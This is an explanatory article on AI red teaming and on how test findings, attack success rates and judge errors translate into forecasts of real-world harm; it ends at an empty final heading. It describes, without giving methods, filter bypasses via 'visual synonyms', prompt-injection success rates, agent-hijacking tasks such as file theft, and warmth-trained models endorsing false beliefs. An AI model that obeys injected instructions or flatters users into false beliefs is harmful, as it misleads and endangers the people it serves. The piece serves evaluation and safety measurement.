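# Predicting the effects of deployed AI systems from adversarial testing, and how field outcomes differ

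## What adversarial testing finds and what a forecast needs

Adversarial testing, which most of the industry calls red teaming, means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail in order to learn how it fails. The testers may be the developer's staff, outside specialists in fields such as medicine or law, members of the public at an organised event, or AI models that write attacks automatically. They look for weaknesses an attacker could exploit, things the system does badly, and biases in how it treats people. Developers do much of this work before release, when they can still add safeguards or hold the product back.

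Deciding whether to release an AI system requires predicting what will happen afterwards. A developer whose chatbot gave one tester dangerous medical advice needs to know how many customers will get the same advice and whether anyone will act on it. The developer cannot answer either question from a single failed test without making inferences about the customers, the safeguards and the people who might be hurt.

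Red teaming is much older than AI. As Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in 1812 with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. American simulations during the Cold War kept the colours and cast the Soviet Union as red, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to work on the defences of classified computer systems. AI companies took the term from computer security, where a red team tries to get into a particular network, but its meaning has become looser. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University wrote in 2025 that, to many people, an AI red team is simply a group that tries to get a model to produce unwanted outputs. It wrote this after a workshop with academics, officials and companies, where participants acknowledged that the field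 had no best practices yet.

### What testers write down

A finding is one documented failure together with the conditions that produced it. OpenAI's outside testers commonly record the prompt and the output (or the whole conversation), the category of the problem, a risk level on a scale such as low, medium or high, and how they chose that level (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2024). Microsoft's red team, which has tested more than 100 products, breaks a finding down into the system under attack, the actor the testers imitate, the weakness that let the attack through, and the impact (*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025).

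Impact is the damage a failure could do, and in a red team's records it is usually a tester's judgement. A field outcome is what happens to people, organisations or property once the system is in real use, and somebody has to observe it. Readers can easily mistake the impact column for a record of field outcomes.

Testers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. Testers of the DALL-E image generators found a class of "visual synonyms" that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after each finding. A forecaster can't tell from either finding how many customers would have encountered the failure, because testers looking for failures have no reason to count the ordinary uses in which nothing went wrong.

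A tally of findings by topic doesn't supply the missing count either. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six publicly documented exercises and found three kinds of team: hand-picked experts, crowds of paid workers or event visitors, and language models. The crowds had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task and drifted towards topics where harmful outputs came quickly, so harder topics might go untested. Two of the other exercises ran for six or seven months. If one team reports fifty failures on insults and two on fraud, the difference may reflect only how its members divided their time.

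### Model, product, whole system

Two red teams can report on "the same" AI and have tested different objects. Scale, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, summarises a useful distinction from its own researchers. A model is the trained neural network. A product is an application built on one or more models, with whatever filters, tools and interface the developer adds. A system is the product in its setting, including the people who use it: a university student working with an educational app, for instance. (Usage varies. Ahmad and colleagues call the product a system and leave the users out.)

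The version of a system that testers attack affects how well their findings apply after deployment. Ahmad and colleagues describe the options from early to late. Testing an early model without safeguards gives a first idea of its capabilities, but generally not their full extent, and it doesn't show how safe any product the company plans to release will be. A pre-release version with filters is closer to the live service, but may still lack its account bans and monitoring. Only the live product has all the safeguards, so the most realistic test comes after the public has access, too late to inform the decision to release.

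A finding from a bare model overstates the danger if the product's filters would have stopped the output, and understates it if the product gives the model a web browser or a payment system, since a harmless wrong answer can then become a wrong purchase. CSET gives the example of hacking, where how much a criminal gains from a language model depends on the criminal's skill, how they use the model, and the network they are attacking. Testing the model alone can't account for the network. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) goes further, arguing that red teams should test systems rather than models and should base their imagined attackers on intelligence about real ones.

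### Four predictions

People ask a red team's findings to support at least four different predictions, and the evidence each one needs is different.

The most modest forecast is of which failures will occur at all. A test finding is very useful here because it shows that the failure is possible. The forecast can still be wrong, because testers may find a failure that no customer ever triggers or overlook one that customers meet in the first week. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) calls one cause of these oversights the "threat-model coverage gap", meaning the difference between the population the testers had in mind and the population that gets the system. It argues that the missed harms cluster in languages other than English and in countries outside the West.

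A developer replacing an old model with a new one may mainly want to know whether a known failure will become more or less common. Other decisions depend on the failure's rate, the share of real interactions in which it occurs. Suppose a failure occurs in 4 of every 100,000 real conversations with the old model and 6 of every 100,000 with the new one. A test that gave 40 and 60 would get the direction and the proportional increase right but overstate both rates tenfold. That might be good enough for choosing between the two models, but it would be useless for deciding how many staff to hire to handle complaints.

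These three predictions match the checks that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) apply to OpenAI's forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method gives a new model the opening of real past conversations and measures how its next reply fails. After release, they check whether their list missed any important kind of failure, whether known failures moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast rates were to the actual ones. They consider the rate the most ambitious of the three, since accurate rates also give the right direction.

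Their checks cover only the model's behaviour. The fourth prediction, what harm follows, requires facts about people that test transcripts don't contain. For example, a false statement about a drug dose may injure a patient who doesn't notice the error but have no effect on a pharmacist who does.

### From finding to harm, as a product

The route from a finding to a field outcome can be written as a multiplication:

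expected harms = interactions × share that reach the triggering situation × chance of failure there × chance that nothing catches the failure × chance that harm follows

A hypothetical chatbot holds 100 million conversations a week. One in 10,000 reaches a situation that can trigger a fault, and the chatbot fails in 2% of those. Filters or alert users catch half of the failures, and 1% of the rest hurt somebody.

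| Link | Value | Left per week |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 100,000,000 |
| Reach the triggering situation | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fail there | 2% | 200 |
| Escape every safeguard | 50% | 100 |
| Lead to harm | 1% | 1 |

The expected average is one harm a week. If the harms happen independently, about 37% of weeks will have none, so one week without harm after release proves very little.

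Red teaming mostly informs the third row, though a tester's success rate is not the same as a customer's chance of encountering the failure. The developer can get the first row from its servers. The second depends on what people do with the product, so some researchers reweight test results to reflect real use. The last row is the hardest to fill. Field tests, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as assessing risks under normal use, come closer to measuring it than attacks do. NIST, the US standards agency, has run a pilot that includes field testing, model testing and red teaming.

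A forecast multiplies its links together, so a tenfold error in any one of them becomes a tenfold error in the answer. If one conversation in 1,000 reaches the situation instead of one in 10,000, the chatbot causes ten harms a week, or about 520 a year instead of the predicted 52. If instead the chance of failure is really 0.2%, it causes one harm every ten weeks. A developer who spends months refining the failure rate but guesses at the last link therefore gains little accuracy.

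The safeguards are a partial exception. The forecast already assumes that they let half the failures through, so an error there means the actual harm can be at most double the forecast. It can still be ten times lower, because filters that catch 95% of failures let through only one in twenty, which would mean one harm every ten weeks.

Errors in several links can compound or cancel. Suppose the forecaster's estimates of the situation, the failure and the harm are each off by a factor of three. If all three errors are in the same direction, the forecast is off by a factor of 27. If each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, independently of the others, the typical error is closer to a factor of seven. A tenfold overestimate in one link can also cancel a tenfold underestimate in another, leaving the total correct, and the forecast will then look sound until one of the two links changes.

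Multiplying the chances of each step works only if each chance is measured on the cases that got through the previous step. Suppose a filter catches the crude failures and misses the plausible ones. The failures that reach people are then more dangerous than average, so a harm rate measured on all failures will be too low. Layered safeguards raise a similar problem. Two filters that each miss half of the failures let a quarter through if their misses are independent, but half if both miss the same ones.

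The numbers also change over time. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known way around the safeguards can speed up misuse. The share of conversations that reach the triggering situation then rises sharply, even though the model hasn't changed.

### What red teaming can show

According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none, and its results are best read as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". A finding shows that, on the day of the test, the tested version of the system had an above-zero chance of failing on some input.

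Microsoft's red team values red teaming for finding kinds of harm that benchmarks don't cover yet. A benchmark runs every model through the same set of questions so that their scores can be compared, while red teamers adapt to the product they are testing. The team also accepts that one harmful output doesn't show how likely such outputs are, which is the most important limit for forecasting. Red teamers' findings can still be used for measurement later. For example, OpenAI turned prompts from its DALL-E 3 testers into automated tests that it could run repeatedly.

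The harshest criticism came from Feffer and colleagues in 2024. They reviewed the six exercises and about a hundred research papers and found no agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it or what testers should report. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. They wrote that appeals to red teaming "as a panacea for every possible risk verge on security theater", a show of protection that mostly reassures the audience. People often quote the phrase without its qualifications. Feffer and colleagues had only public material, and they conceded that in every exercise red teaming had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. They were criticising the use of red teaming to calm regulators, and CSET and Microsoft's team take a similar view on that point.

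A second red team might not find the same failures as the first. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite research that casts doubt on whether red teaming gives reproducible results, and they note that the results can change with the team's members, their instructions and the number of attack rounds. If so, even the modest prediction of which failures will occur depends partly on who did the testing. They add that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low.

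The same paper uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. Tests can make a system look more useful or safer than it turns out to be. Most of the evidence the paper cites comes from benchmarks, so it bears on red teaming only indirectly. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as the originals. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

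Red teaming is still useful even though forecasts of failure rates have improved. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI keeps red teaming for rare and severe failures, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

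## What an attack success rate measures

Red teams that run many attacks usually summarise the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge (a person or another AI model) counted as producing the unwanted behaviour. The rate depends on several decisions by the testers, so two teams can get very different rates from the same model. This makes it an unreliable estimate of the chance of failure that a forecast needs.

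Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft work through those decisions in detail in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). They compare an attack success rate to the result of a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment, doctors care about these figures because they are evidence of how future patients will do. An attack success rate likewise estimates an underlying probability, and the testers need to say which one.

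### Three choices behind every rate

The underlying probability has a definite value only once the testers have specified a threat model, which Chouldechova and colleagues write as three components, *M* = (*s*, *D*, *C*).

The criterion of success, *s*, takes a request and the system's response and returns 1 if the response is the unwanted behaviour and 0 if it isn't. It represents an ideal verdict, such as the one an expert would reach by carefully applying a company's policy. Testers can rarely consult such an expert on every output, so they use a judge instead.

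The goal distribution, *D*, describes what the attackers want, such as a phishing website, and how often they want each thing. Testers use a finite list of harmful requests, which they treat as a sample from *D*.

The conditions, *C*, cover the attacker's constraints and resources, such as what they know about the system and how many tries they get.

If the system answers each request once, the attack success probability is

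α = P[*s*(*L*(*P*); *P*) = 1], with *P* drawn from *D*

where *L*(*P*) is the response of system *L* to request *P*. In words, α is the chance that the response to a randomly drawn request meets the criterion.

Test conditions alone can change an attack success rate substantially. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

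### Comparing two rates

People mostly use attack success rates to make comparisons, such as between a new model and an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for these comparisons. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate is a good estimate of its own probability.

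Their example of incoherence is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways of getting Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat to comply with harmful requests. Huang's method, which changed only the settings that control how the model picks its words, scored 89%. A rival method, which added text to the request, scored 31%. But Huang's team generated 392 responses per request with its own method, used a scoring model to choose the most promising one, and judged only that one. It generated a single response per request with the rival method. The 89% is therefore roughly the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% is the chance that a single response does, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

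Chouldechova's team uses requests written by Chu and colleagues as an example of invalid measurement. The 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. Models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. Some were harmless, such as a request in the adult content category for tips on using adult dating apps. Chu's team reported that attacks on political topics succeeded more than 80% of the time on two OpenAI models, despite the company's ban on political campaigning. Chouldechova's team read the ten political requests against the policy and found that answering one would clearly break it and answering two clearly would not. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model could do something rather than telling it to. The 80% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the models broke the policy, even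 if it is an accurate count of answers.

Comparisons between topics can also mislead. If a model fails more often on adult content than on crime, the testers may just have written easier requests about adult content. Chouldechova's team considers the comparison clearly reasonable when the requests on each topic follow the distribution of what users ask the deployed system. A forecaster also needs requests that follow this distribution, but red teams seldom choose them that way.

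### Counting tries

Language models pick their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed the next time. If a request succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Most published attack success rates give the share of attack goals achieved rather than the share of attempts that worked, so allowing more tries per goal raises the rate. A request that succeeds on 2% of tries succeeds about 64% of the time if any of 50 tries counts (1 − 0.98^50), even though the attack and the model are the same.

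*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as achieved only if every try succeeds. A request that works 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of meeting that standard over ten tries. This rule is useful for judging how dependable an attack is. To judge whether a patient attacker will eventually get through, testers can instead count a goal as achieved if any try succeeds.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much of Huang's result came from the counting. They used Huang's 100 requests, the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and the original 49 settings. They added two settings with a higher temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. They drew 49 responses for each request at each setting, almost 250,000 per model.

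With the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-try success rate stayed at about 20% at every setting except the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries climbed as the temperature rose. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed and raised others from practically no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-try average, but over 49 tries a small chance is often enough to produce a success. So most of the apparent advantage of the riskier settings came from counting a request as a success if any of its 49 tries worked, although the smaller model's one-try rate did rise more noticeably with temperature.

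The team then sampled about 50 responses to each of Chu's 160 requests from the 7-billion-parameter model, using no attack and a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in Chu's study had scored 88% on this model, also with about 50 tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate. The 83% is also a poor measure of how dangerous the model is, since many of the requests were harmless. But the result suggests that a sophisticated attack may achieve little more than repeating the plain request many times.

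### Why an average can't go into the formula

The formula above gives forecasters the right many-try rate from a one-try rate alone only if every goal is equally hard. The table shows three hypothetical models that all have a one-try rate of 2% over 100 goals.

| Chance of success per try | One-try rate | Any of 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for every goal | 2% | 64% |
| 4% for 50 goals, zero for the rest | 2% | 44% |
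| 20% for 10 goals, zero for the rest | 2% | 10% |

When the goals differ in difficulty, the formula always overestimates the success rate over repeated attempts. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for a hundred. Some of the attacks evidently had very little chance of succeeding, however often the testers repeated them.

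The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same pattern on a smaller scale. In its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, testers tried to make an AI agent carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25 attempts. If the five tasks had been equally easy, the rate would have reached almost 100%.

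Which of two attacks has the higher success rate can depend on the number of tries. Suppose one always works on 20% of goals and never on the others, while another works 5% of the time on every goal. The first has the higher success rate with one try per goal (20% versus 5%), but the second has the higher rate with fifty (92% versus 20%). *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports such reversals in real tests. It also gives a method for predicting many-try rates from a few tries per goal, by fitting a curve (a beta distribution) to how the chance of success varies between goals. The method needs the results for each goal, not just their average.

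### Errors by the judge

So far we have assumed that the judge is always right. In practice, judges miss some real failures and flag some outputs that are fine. When real failures are rare, the incorrect flags can easily outnumber the real failures.

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 5% of good outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs:

| | Outputs | Flagged by the judge |
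|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 90 |
| Good outputs | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

The testers report 5.85%, nearly six times the truth, and about 85% of the flagged outputs are fine. In general,

expected reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good outputs that it flags. The reported rate also barely responds to real changes. If the developer eliminated the failure completely, the figure would fall only to 5%. If the failure became twice as common, it would rise only to 6.7%.

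Counting an attack as successful if any of many tries works makes this worse, because every extra response gives the judge another chance to be wrong. With the same 5% rate of wrong flags, and independent errors, a model that never fails would appear to fail on 92% of requests if each were tried 50 times. Chouldechova's team assumed a perfect judge in its repeated-sampling argument, so judge errors may have produced some of the 83% above.

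*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four AI judges against 6,642 human labels, using outputs that five kinds of attack had drawn from four open models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. In one comparison, an attack that samples many variations of a request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for outputs wrongly flagged as harmful. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong.

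These results probably understate the judges' accuracy on a typical test. To save labour, the researchers asked people to label only outputs that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The study is good evidence that flagged outputs need checking, but the near-chance accuracy doesn't apply to all outputs.

A judge that makes different errors on different models can make equally safe models appear to differ in safety. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs. But it flags a larger share of one system's outputs, both failures and acceptable ones, so the reported failure rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a study in which the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. Under a rule-based judge, attacks succeeded 24%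 of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, they succeeded 64% of the time on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

### Correcting for the judge

If the testers know the judge's two error rates, they can work backwards to the true rate. The correction comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for failure rates:

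estimated true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example this is (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%, which is the true rate. The error rates come from a calibration set, a batch of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled.

The correction worked well in simulations reported in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The simulations used a mediocre judge, 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration outputs, with 10,000 runs for each of 21 true rates. The corrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

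If the judge is hardly better than chance, its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are nearly equal, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable. If the two rates are exactly equal, the judge's flags contain no information about the true attack success rate, and no formula can recover it from them.

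Rare failures are hard to measure even with a decent judge, because the corrected rate depends on a small difference between two larger numbers. Suppose the testers believe the judge in the example flags 5% of good outputs. If it really flags 6%, they will report a corrected rate of about 2.2%, more than double the true rate. If it really flags 4%, the corrected rate will be below zero.

Estimating the judge's false positive rate precisely enough takes a lot of hand labelling. With 200 good outputs in the calibration set, the margin of error on the corrected rate is about 3.5 percentage points, which is too wide to measure a 1% failure rate. Cutting it to half a point would take roughly 10,000 hand-labelled outputs. People could reach the same precision without a judge by labelling about 1,500 outputs chosen at random.

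Lee and colleagues derive a general formula for when using a corrected judge is better than using the same amount of human labelling alone. For a judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of output, this is the case only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. Many attack success rates fall in that range, but most failure rates in ordinary use are far below it.

For rare failures, it makes more sense to have people recheck the outputs the judge flags. In the example, they would read 585 outputs and find 90 real failures, which gives an estimate of 0.9%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* takes this approach, multiplying the reported rate by the share of flags that are correct. Rechecking can't recover the failures the judge missed, but in this example those are only a tenth of the total.

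The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates, on failures and on non-failures, are the same for the test outputs as for the calibration set. Lee and colleagues show that the share of failures can differ between the two sets. The assumption is risky when testers reuse an old calibration set on a new model, because judges' accuracy varies so much between models and attacks. It is safer to label some outputs from each combination of model and attack that the report covers.

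### Using a rate in a forecast

A forecaster can use an attack success rate only if the test report states what counted as success, where the requests came from, which version of the system the testers attacked, and which safeguards and settings it had. The report also has to give the number of requests, the number of tries at each, and the rule for combining the tries. It also has to include the judge's false positive and false negative rates for each model and type of attack, and the number of human labels used to estimate those rates.

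Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define the attack success rate ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code. Readers usually can't correct the number afterwards unless the testers kept detailed records of individual attempts. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection rates for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no such test for Gemini 3.

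The number of tries matters most, because using the wrong kind of rate can make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose 1,000 attackers each make 50 tries, and each try has a 2% chance of success. They would get about 1,000 harmful responses in total, and about 640 of the attackers would get at least one. A forecaster who multiplied the 50,000 tries by the 64% rate would predict 32,000 harmful responses. The one-try rate is the right one for counting harmful responses. Counting successful attackers requires the many-try rate and a rough idea of how persistent real attackers are.

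Results for each goal are better still, since an average can combine trivial failures with serious ones. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The 57% average covers both, though the theft would do far more damage.

None of this applies to red teaming meant only to discover problems. Chouldechova and colleagues say that their argument doesn't cover all red teaming, and that some red teaming neither can nor should produce measurements. For instance, OpenAI didn't need a success rate to act when its testers heard GPT-4o imitate a user's voice.

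## From a test failure to its expected frequency in use

An attack success rate, even if measured perfectly, covers only the inputs testers chose to try and doesn't measure how often users send those inputs. Attack testing therefore doesn't show which failures users will encounter most often. A failure that testers triggered fifty times may be rarer in use than one they triggered once.

### Fault-hunting and use-based testing

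*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two ways of testing software. In debug testing, which includes red teaming, testers pick the inputs they think are most likely to break a program, so that programmers can fix what breaks. In operational testing, they draw inputs at random, with the same frequencies as in real use, and wait for failures.

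For each fault, the paper separates two probabilities. The failure rate is the chance that an input from real use triggers the fault, and the detection rate is the chance that a tester's input does. Debug testers try to make the detection rate as high as possible. The two rates need not be related, so a fault that testers find easily may be triggered often or almost never in use.

The failure rate of the whole program is

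θ = sum of *Q*(*t*) over every input *t* that fails

where *Q* is the usage distribution, meaning how often each input occurs in real use. Frankl and colleagues assume that an input either always fails or never does. A language model may fail on the same input only some of the time, so each *Q*(*t*) has to be multiplied by the input's elicitation probability, the chance that the model produces the unwanted behaviour when it answers that input once.

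Whether debug or operational testing leaves a program more reliable depends on the faults and on how long the testing lasts. In one of the paper's examples, a program has 20 faults. The largest affects one real use in 1,000, and debug testers are good at finding it. The other 19 each affect one use in 10,000, and debug testers almost never find them. After 400 tests, with every discovered fault fixed, the program fails on average in 2.26 of every 1,000 uses under debug testing and 2.50 under operational testing. After 10,000 tests, the figures are 1.9 and 0.7, because operational testing has by then found most of the smaller faults.

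Frankl and colleagues use "the debugger's nightmare" for the worst case of debug testing, in which testers find and fix one failure after another but the program becomes no more reliable, because hardly any user would have encountered those failures. They still consider debug testing useful when failures are very rare, since operational testing then has almost no chance of producing one. Debug testing may remove such failures, though it can't show that they are gone.

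### How unevenly faults appear

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published the best-known evidence on how much faults differ in frequency. He examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces his figures. The table groups the faults by how long one user would wait, on average, to see each one.

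| Average wait for one user | Share of faults | Share of failures that users see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two groups of faults that appear least often contain about 62% of the faults but cause only 2.9% of the failures, while the two that appear most often contain 1.4% of the faults and cause nearly 54% of the failures. A fault in the bottom row appears about 3,200 times as often as one in the top row. The pattern was almost the same in all nine products, and the rarest group made up between 31% and 34% of the faults in each. *Software reliability* describes an experiment in which repeated runs of software on independently generated inputs also showed that failure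 rates vary widely from one error to another.

If a red team found ten faults from a population like this one, without regard to how common they were, about six would be so rare that a single user would wait more than a thousand years to see any given one. With millions of users, somebody would still see it within days. Cobb and Mills conclude that testing every path through a program wastes most of the budget on such faults. They were promoting use-based testing, and their conclusion assumes that path testing finds rare and common faults equally easily. The percentages also come from conventional programs of the 1980s, so they may not hold for a chatbot.

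Parts of a system that fail many tests can even go on to fail less in use than other parts. Fenton and Neil (1999) describe data from two releases of a large commercial system made up of hundreds of modules in *Software metrics*. In both releases, almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that then showed almost no faults in operation. They suggest that testers had examined some modules thoroughly and programmers had fixed what they found, while other modules looked clean because hardly anyone had tested them. They had no data on testing effort, so they couldn't confirm this. Similarly, if an AI developer concentrates its repairs on the topics with the most test failures, those topics could then produce fewer failures in use than others. Forecasters should at least repeat the tests on the repaired system before estimating how often it will fail.

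### Reweighting test results

If testers know how often each kind of input occurs in real use, they can correct for having tested some kinds too much and others too little. The correction is

failure rate in use = average over test inputs of (failure × real frequency ÷ test frequency)

where "failure" is 1 if the system failed on that input and 0 if it didn't. An input that is ten times as common in the test as in real use counts for a tenth of its face value. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

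Suppose a chatbot receives three kinds of conversation:

| Kind of conversation | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0.001% | 1 |
| Ambiguous | 1% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Hostile | 0.1% | 20% | 20 |
| All | 100% | 0.026% | 26 |

A red team skips the ordinary conversations and splits its tests evenly between ambiguous and hostile ones. It finds failures in 10.25% of tests, the average of 0.5% for ambiguous conversations and 20% for hostile ones. That average is about 390 times the failure rate in use.

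The team weights each failure by dividing its kind's share of traffic by its share of the test. Ambiguous conversations make up 50% of the test and 1% of traffic, so each failure counts as 0.02. Hostile ones make up 50% of the test and 0.1% of traffic, so each failure counts as 0.002. In 1,000 tests the team can expect 2.5 ambiguous failures and 100 hostile ones, for a weighted total of 2.5 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.002 = 0.25. Dividing by 1,000 gives 25 failures per 100,000 conversations. The one failure per 100,000 that this estimate misses comes from ordinary conversations, which the team never tested.

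The test produces forty times as many failures in hostile conversations as in ambiguous ones, but reweighting to match real use reduces that ratio to four. If ambiguous conversations made up 5% of traffic instead of 1%, they would cause more failures than hostile ones (25 per 100,000 against 20), and the test results would not change.

### Where reweighting breaks

The formula cannot account for situations the testers never tried, because their test frequency is zero and there is no result to weight. In the example, this omission has little effect on the estimate, because ordinary conversations cause only one failure in 26. But if the chatbot failed in 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the true rate would be about 124 failures per 100,000 conversations, and the red team would still report 25.

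The estimates of real frequencies may also be wrong. Before release, a developer may have only a rough idea of what share of users will be hostile. If the share turns out to be 1% rather than 0.1%, the chatbot will fail about 206 times per 100,000 conversations, eight times the forecast, even if every failure rate in the test was correct. A developer with an earlier product can reduce this error by sampling that product's traffic.

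Adding a few ordinary conversations to the test fills the gap in coverage but makes the estimate unstable. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 tests are ordinary conversations and that the team splits the rest evenly as before. Ordinary conversations are now 1% of the test and 98.9% of traffic, so a failure in one of them has a weight of about 99. The team will almost certainly see no such failure and will report about 25 per 100,000. In roughly one of every 10,000 repetitions of the test, it will see one and report nearly 10,000 per 100,000. The method is correct on average, but a single estimate will almost always be slightly too low and, very rarely, far too high. Testers can detect this risk by checking how much of the total weight falls on a few inputs.

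Reweighting by category also assumes that the test inputs in each category resemble the real ones. A professional red teamer's hostile prompts may succeed 20% of the time and an angry customer's only 1%. Knowing the exact share of traffic that is hostile would not correct for this difference. Narrower categories reduce the mismatch, but each then has fewer tests, and the developer needs to know the real frequency of every one.

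### When nothing fails

Sometimes the testers see no failures at all. If they drew *N* conversations at random from real use, and the failure rate is θ, the chance that none of them fails is

(1 − θ)^*N*

If a system fails each random trial independently with probability θ, the probability of seeing no failures in *N* trials is (1 − θ)^*N*, which is about e^(−*N*θ) when θ is small. This probability drops to 5% when θ is about 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after *N* random trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*N*. If the rate were higher, *N* trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time.

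A thousand test conversations without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 300 per 100,000. The chatbot in the example, which fails 26 times per 100,000, would pass a test of that size 77% of the time. Showing that its rate is no higher than 26 per 100,000 would take about 11,500 conversations without a failure. Even after a million conversations without a failure, the bound allows up to 300 failures a week for a system that handles 100 million conversations a week. The bound also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only 90% of them, the limit rises to about 3.3/*N*.

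This calculation doesn't work for hand-picked trials. It requires each trial to have the same chance of failure as a random conversation from real use, and an input that a tester chose may have a higher or lower chance. If testers write 20 prompts and try each one 50 times without a failure, the 1,000 clean results apply only to those 20 prompts.

Passing a thousand adversarial tests shows that a system will be safer in ordinary use only if no ordinary situation is more likely to cause a failure than the attacks were. For example, a chatbot that refuses anything resembling an attack could pass all thousand tests and still give the wrong drug dose to one in a hundred customers who ask politely.

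Random sampling within a category gives a valid bound for that category. Suppose testers draw 1,000 conversations at random from the real hostile ones, which make up 0.1% of traffic, and see no failures. The failure rate among hostile conversations is probably below 0.3%, so they probably cause at most about 0.3 failures per 100,000 conversations overall. Reaching the same bound from unsorted traffic would take a million conversations.

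### Searching for failures while keeping the rate

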